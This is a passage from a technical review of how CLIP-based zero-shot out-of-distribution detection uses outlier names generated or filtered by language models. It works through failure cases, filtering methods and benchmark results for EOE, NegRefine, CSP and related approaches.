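3. Two answers count as consistent if they share at least 45 of those 50 pictures and their average text vectors are nearly identical.
4. If the largest group of consistent answers contains at least half of them all, the system uses the description. Otherwise it uses only the class name.

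The method compares the retrieved pictures instead of the wording because two lists can describe the same animal in different words. The full system also runs an object detector that recognises 600 kinds of object, and compares the names of the objects it finds with the descriptions. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with ImageNet-1K as the known list.

| System | iNaturalist | Average of four far sets |
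|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.9 | 42.7 |
| All descriptions, no detector | 41.2 | 49.0 |
| All descriptions, with detector | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Consistent descriptions, no detector | 23.7 | 40.5 |
| Consistent descriptions, with detector | 22.9 | 37.7 |

The filter lowers the full system's average error by about ten points, mostly because of iNaturalist. The full system's average error is five points lower than MCM's, and about half of that gain depends on the object detector. So the filter mainly offsets error that the descriptions had added, and the descriptions it keeps add a modest benefit of their own.

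Simpler filters gave most of the same improvement. FPR95 was 40.8% both when the researchers used the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own words and when they asked the model to judge its own answers, about seven points lower than when they used every description. The picture-based filter did better still, but it requires a varied collection of images, which here came from the known classes' training set.

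A consistency filter also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If every answer describes the hen as bare-headed, the description passes. Applied to outlier names, the filter might also remove useful ones, because a language model may produce an apt but unusual name in only one of three lists. Cao and colleagues generated three lists for each set of known classes, so they could have compared recurring names with those that appear only once, but they don't report doing so.

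### Known classes that the language model doesn't understand

A language model is most likely to invent names when it can't interpret the user's list of known classes. If the classes are catalogue numbers of machine parts, the model can continue the series with plausible numbers, but it can't determine which numbers belong to real parts or what those parts look like.

Cao and colleagues suggest falling back on MCM for such lists, but this depends on the model identifying gaps in its own knowledge. Dai and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, because self-judgement removed most of the harm from false or vague descriptions. However, they tested everyday ImageNet classes, and a model's self-judgement may be less accurate for rare or new classes.

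MCM also relies on CLIP to link names to images. CLIP was trained on captions from the internet, so it probably handles catalogue numbers poorly too. Meyer found that rejection worked poorly, with or without generated names, whenever CLIP classified the known classes poorly. The fallback avoids adding unhelpful generated names, but it can't make up for known names that CLIP can't link to images. Cao and colleagues' other suggestion, describing the unfamiliar classes in words, might help more if CLIP received the descriptions as well.

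### Names that are too general

A broad name does harm when it fits a picture of a known class better than the known name does. Esmaeilpour and colleagues give an example from TinyImageNet, where "espresso" is a known class. ZOC's decoder learned its words from COCO captions, so it tends to produce "coffee" for espresso photos. ZOC still accepts two of the three espresso photos shown, but it rejects the third because "coffee" and the other generated words take most of the total probability.

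Invented similarities for two photos of espresso, both of which "coffee" also describes correctly, show how small the difference can be. If a typical photo scores 0.31 for "espresso" and 0.29 for "coffee", the known name, "espresso", keeps 0.88 of the total at a temperature of 0.01. If a less typical photo scores 0.29 and 0.30, the known name's share is 0.27, the same as for the zebra photo after "giraffe" joined the list.

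The same figure also shows the opposite error, in which ZOC accepts an image from an outlier class, guacamole. ZOC rejects two of the three guacamole photos but accepts the third because the known name "frying pan" contributes more than the generated words. This is probably because COCO captions rarely mention guacamole, so the decoder generates broader words that fit the picture less closely. A general name can therefore fail by matching an outlier image too weakly, as well as by matching images of known classes.

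CLIP tends to score specific names higher than broad ones. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives the example of a picture from ImageNet's "daisy" class that scores 0.319 for "daisy", 0.342 for "african daisy" and 0.348 for "blue-eyed african daisy". This tendency usually protects a specific known name from a broader generated one. If "animal" scores 0.24 on the earlier horse photo, where "horse" scores 0.29, it takes less than one percent of the total. If it scores 0.25 on the zebra photo, where "horse" scores 0.26, it lowers the share for "horse" from 0.997 to 0.73. The broad name then helps separate the two photos with little effect on the horse photo.

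The protection fails when CLIP can't detect the features that distinguish the known class from the rest of its broader category. This may be why descriptions containing "dog" were a problem for Alaskan malamutes. CLIP has to recognise the breed before "Alaskan malamute" can score clearly higher than "dog", and it may fail to do so in a small or badly lit picture.

Zero-shot rejection can also fail when the generated name adds a detail to a broad word. CSP, the 2024 dictionary method, combines adjectives with general nouns such as "creature", "area" and "item". These names catch many outliers, but "pinnate-leaved item" scores 0.291 on a picture of a leaf-shaped necklace. The correct name, "necklace", scores 0.289, and CSP rejects the picture. It also rejects a picture of a bee on a flower, where "bee" scores 0.302 and "tickseed sunflower" scores 0.319. Each outlier name describes something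 in its picture, so deleting it as false would be a mistake.

Ansari and colleagues handle such pictures by joining the names. They take the five known names and the five rival names that fit a picture best, and compare the picture with all 25 combinations. "Necklace and pinnate-leaved item" scores 0.340, well above 0.291 for the rival alone, so "necklace" must describe something that the rival misses. For each combination, they calculate

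exp(joined/τ) / (exp(joined/τ) + exp(rival/τ))

where "joined" and "rival" are the two similarities and τ is 0.01. They double the largest result and add it to the usual score. For the necklace, the result is 0.993. If adding the known name changes nothing, it is 0.5.

CLIP tends to give detailed text higher scores, so a joined name can score higher even if half of it is wrong, and the method has to allow for this. In one of the paper's examples, the similarity of an outlier rises by 0.0158, which gives a result of 0.83. Twice this result plus the usual score is at most 2.66, below the threshold of 2.85, so the system correctly rejects the picture. The margin between an outlier and a crowded picture of a known class could be much smaller than in the paper's examples.

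### Names that are secretly known

"Pony" is a more serious problem than "animal" because it describes many horses at least as well as "horse" does. If "pony" scores 0.29 on the horse photo from the earlier example, the same as "horse", the share for "horse" falls from 0.993 to 0.50. If a photo of a small, shaggy horse scores 0.31 for "pony" and 0.29 for "horse", the share falls to 0.12. The system would then treat a real horse as more foreign than the zebra, whose share was 0.27 with "giraffe" on the list.

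Several names on GPT-3.5's list for ImageNet overlap with known classes: "Hot air balloon" with "balloon", "Tropical coral reef" with "coral reef", and "Volcanic eruption" with "volcano". Nine of the names are beaches, including "Summer beach" and "Sandy beach with palm trees", and Ansari and colleagues give "beach" as the name of an ImageNet class. The far prompt was for things with no direct relation to the known classes, so GPT-3.5 clearly didn't check its answers against the thousand names it had received.

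These overlaps would barely affect the benchmark score. With 50 validation pictures per class, balloons, coral reefs, volcanoes and beaches make up only 0.4% of the known pictures, well within the 5% that can be rejected under FPR95. The system could therefore score almost the same while rejecting every balloon, which would matter to a user who needs to recognise them.

EOE's score probably softens the damage. If its temperature is 1, as the published results suggest, pictures rank by a − βb − (1 − β)m, where a is the best known similarity, b the best generated one and m the average. Suppose m is 0.18 for these three invented pictures:

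| Picture | a | b | Score at β = 0.25 | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary known picture | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.115 | 0.10 |
| Balloon, with "hot air balloon" on the list | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.088 | −0.01 |
| Landscape (outlier) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.033 | −0.05 |

With EOE's default β of 0.25, the balloon's score is closer to that of the ordinary known picture than to that of the landscape, but raising β to 1 reverses this. An overlapping name therefore does much less harm when the penalty is mild.

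### Why the hard rule accepts everything

The hard rule tested by Cao and colleagues gives a picture the lowest possible score whenever a generated name is the best match, even by a small margin. On NINCO and the split food collection, this happened to more than 5% of known pictures, so the system accepted every outlier.

This result did not occur on Textures, although that test used the same known ImageNet pictures as the NINCO test, so the difference must come from the names. The far prompt's scenery names scored highest on fewer than 5% of the ImageNet pictures, despite the beaches and balloons. The names for the NINCO test, which presumably came from the near prompt, scored highest on more than 5%.

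A generated name can score highest on a known picture by mistake, so the hard rule's errors don't show that more than 5% of known pictures had a synonym among the generated names. CLIP-B/16 already picks the wrong known name for about a third of ImageNet pictures. In Dai and colleagues' tests, it misclassified 14% of food pictures when choosing among 101 dishes. If hundreds more dishes are added, some will score highest on known pictures by mistake, even if none of them overlaps with the known classes. Removing overlapping names would therefore not be enough to fix the hard rule.

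The hard rule still ranks pictures to some extent. Its AUROC was 85.4% on the split foods, compared with 92.0% for EOE's score, and 73.2% on NINCO, compared with 76.9% for EOE's score.

### Outlier pictures that are secretly known

Some test pictures, like some generated names, belong to known classes. In a 2023 manual check cited by Ansari and colleagues, Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein examined 400 pictures from each of several outlier sets. They could assign 59.5% of the Places pictures and 25.6% of the Textures pictures to an ImageNet class. Ansari and colleagues repeated the check on SUN and found 26.2%. The share for iNaturalist was only 2.5%.

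A low FPR95 on Places can therefore mean that a system rejects pictures of known classes. If the 59.5% holds for the benchmark's 10,000 Places pictures, about 5,950 of them show a known class. EOE accepts 30.2% of the set, or about 3,020 pictures, so it must reject at least 2,900 that it arguably should accept. A system that made no mistakes would have an FPR95 of nearly 60% on this set, worse than MCM's 44.7%.

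Secretly known names can therefore raise a system's score on the benchmark. If a beach scene in Places matches "Summer beach" better than "beach", the system rejects it, which counts as a success. It is unclear how much of EOE's gain on SUN and Places comes from this. The gain on iNaturalist is less likely to come from this, because few pictures in that dataset show a known class.

Extra names still help on cleaner pictures. Ansari and colleagues tested on iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, NINCO and the outliers that survived the manual check. On those checked outliers, FPR95 was 57.8% for MCM and 41.2% for Jiang and colleagues' dictionary method. ZOC did much worse, at 81.1%, as expected, because COCO words are too general for a class list as specific as ImageNet's. The comparison did not include EOE.

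### Removing overlaps by spelling or similarity

The simplest remedy is to delete any generated name that also appears on the known list. Cao and colleagues do this by string matching, and Ming and colleagues use a similar filter on captions. This removes almost nothing useful, but it catches only exact repeats, so names such as "Pony" and "Tropical coral reef" remain.

A similarity filter, such as the 85% cut-off Cao and colleagues used for ImageNet-20, can catch these variants, but their results suggest that it did not remove the whole problem. The table gives EOE's FPR95 in percent at β = 0.25.

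| Generated names per known class | ImageNet-10 known | ImageNet-20 known |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 5.0 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 16.2 |

Going from one name per class to ten halves the error on ImageNet-10 but raises it almost to MCM's level on ImageNet-20. Additional look-alikes of ImageNet-20's newts and salamanders may resemble the known classes too closely, even after the filter. Without the penalty, ten names per class give an FPR95 of 19.3%, worse than using no names. Chance may also play a part, because the names come from a language model's answers.

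A similarity cut-off is most likely to remove the names of near outliers. "Zebra" and "pony" are both close to "horse", but only "pony" belongs to the known class. Depending on how strict the cut-off is, it might remove both names or keep both. If "zebra" is closer to "horse" than "pony" is, no cut-off can remove "pony" and keep "zebra".

*ANTS* avoids many overlaps by generating look-alikes for only 8% of the known classes. On a long list, the look-alikes of a known class are often known classes too, so generating fewer of them reduces accidental overlaps. This may explain part of the gain from selecting classes, although shorter, more relevant lists also help. But the other 92% of classes get no new look-alikes. Detecting an outlier that resembles one of those classes depends on the descriptions and the initial dictionary words until enough similar pictures arrive to change the selection.

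### Having a language model check the names

NegRefine replaces the similarity cut-off with a question about meaning. Ansari and colleagues use Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, to check each of the about 8,500 dictionary names in CSP's list. They ask whether the name is a proper noun, then whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten known names closest to it. A "yes" to either question removes the name. The check should remove "pony" as a kind of horse but keep "zebra".

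The check removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, including "african daisy" and "calendula" (for "daisy"), "morchella" (for "mushroom") and "tandoor" (for "stove"). Ansari and colleagues considered using WordNet's hierarchy instead, but found it unreliable. It puts "african daisy" beside "daisy" rather than below it, and splits the kinds of mushroom between two branches.

The reason to remove proper nouns is less obvious. CLIP often associates places with their typical scenery, so a place name can match a picture better than the correct class name does. One beach picture scores 0.275 for "beach", 0.306 for "tobago" and 0.315 for "costa rica", although it comes from neither place. Ansari and colleagues argue that removing such names does little harm, since a general word like "island" should catch any real outlier from Tobago.

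The table shows how much the filter and the joined names contribute. It reports FPR95 in percent, with ImageNet-1K as the known list. The average covers iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, NINCO and the manually checked outliers.

| Method | Average | NINCO (near outliers) |
|---|---|---|
| CSP | 34.5 | 68.7 |
| CSP with filtered names | 31.9 | 65.9 |
| CSP with joined names | 31.7 | 63.6 |
| Both (NegRefine) | 30.1 | 62.0 |

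The filter and the joined names help about equally on average, and their benefits partly overlap. With the joined names in use, removing proper nouns lowers the average by 0.6 points and removing subcategories lowers it by 0.9. The 307 subcategories therefore did more harm than the 1,749 proper nouns, and about eight times as much per name. Results on near outliers also improved, so the filter evidently removed more harmful names than useful ones.

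NegRefine helps less when the list of known classes is short. With ImageNet-10 as the known list, it was slightly worse than CSP on both outlier sets (3.9% against 3.3%, and 2.2% against 1.8%). Ansari and colleagues explain that the ten classes in ImageNet-10 are so different that there are few confusions to correct. With ImageNet-20 as the known list, NegRefine was better than CSP, at 2.3% against 3.4%.

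The examples also show how the filter can remove the names of near outliers. Botanists place African daisies and calendulas in different genera from the common daisy. For a gardener's app that uses "daisy" to mean only the common daisy, both are near outliers, and the filter has deleted the names most likely to get them rejected. Whether "african daisy" is secretly known depends on what the user means by "daisy", which is unclear from a list of bare names.

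The proper-noun check would be riskier on a list of car models. A language model would presumably classify "Honda Accord" as a proper noun, yet a system needs names like this to reject unlisted cars. The check makes more sense for a general dictionary than for the answers to EOE's fine-grained prompt.

NegRefine also keeps broad names. "Dog" is not a subcategory of "Alaskan malamute", and "Safari wildlife" is not a subcategory of "zebra", so it would keep both. Reversing the question would remove them, but it would also remove broad names that help, such as "animal" in the zebra example. Esmaeilpour and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a detector should consider how the extra names relate to one another, which ZOC does not do. The joined names partly do this by comparing a known name and its rival on the same picture.

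### Correcting the score instead of the list

Another option is to leave the doubtful names on the list and correct for their average effect, as Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) do in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*. Any large word list mixes true outlier names with secretly known ones, which they call false negatives. They argue that no similarity measure is guaranteed to identify all the false negatives.

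Suppose a fraction τ of the words is secretly known (this τ is not the temperature). The average softmax weight of the true outlier names is then

(average weight of all words − τ × average weight of secretly known words) / (1 − τ)

The system can calculate the first average from the word list. For the second, Peng and colleagues alter the vectors of the known names in ways meant to preserve the names' meaning. They use the altered vectors as stand-ins for the secretly known words, so nobody has to decide whether any particular word belongs on the list.

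In a hypothetical example, a list of 1,000 words contains 30 that are secretly known, ten each for horse, cat and lorry. The other 970 score 0.18 on the horse photo. If each of the ten horse words scores 0.29, the same as "horse", they reduce the known share to 0.09. The stand-ins for horse, cat and lorry have an average weight of one third, because only those for horse match the picture. With τ at 0.03, the correction subtracts 0.03 × 1,000 × ⅓ = 10, which equals the weight of the ten horse words, and the known share returns to about 0.98.

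Jiang and colleagues choose the words farthest from the known names, whereas Peng and colleagues take words from the most crowded regions of the dictionary, as the most representative ones. This selection doesn't deliberately exclude the names of near outliers. Peng and colleagues report the best results so far in several test settings.

They also prove that the estimation error shrinks as the number of words grows. But the bound has little practical use because it contains the factor exp(1.5κ), where κ multiplies the similarities. If κ is 100 (a temperature of 0.01), the factor is about 10⁶⁵. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the bound is.

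The main difficulty is choosing τ. Estimating it would require labelled data, which a zero-shot system doesn't have, so Peng and colleagues treat it as a setting. Some of the overlap remains if τ is too low, while too high a value subtracts weight from true outlier names. In the example, a τ of 0.06 would subtract 20 from a total of about 10 and leave the rival names with a negative weight.

Setting τ too high would also make near outliers harder to reject. The stand-ins for "horse" match a zebra fairly well, so the correction removes more weight from the rival names for a zebra photo than for a landscape. Some of that weight may belong to "giraffe", or to "zebra" itself if the list contains it.
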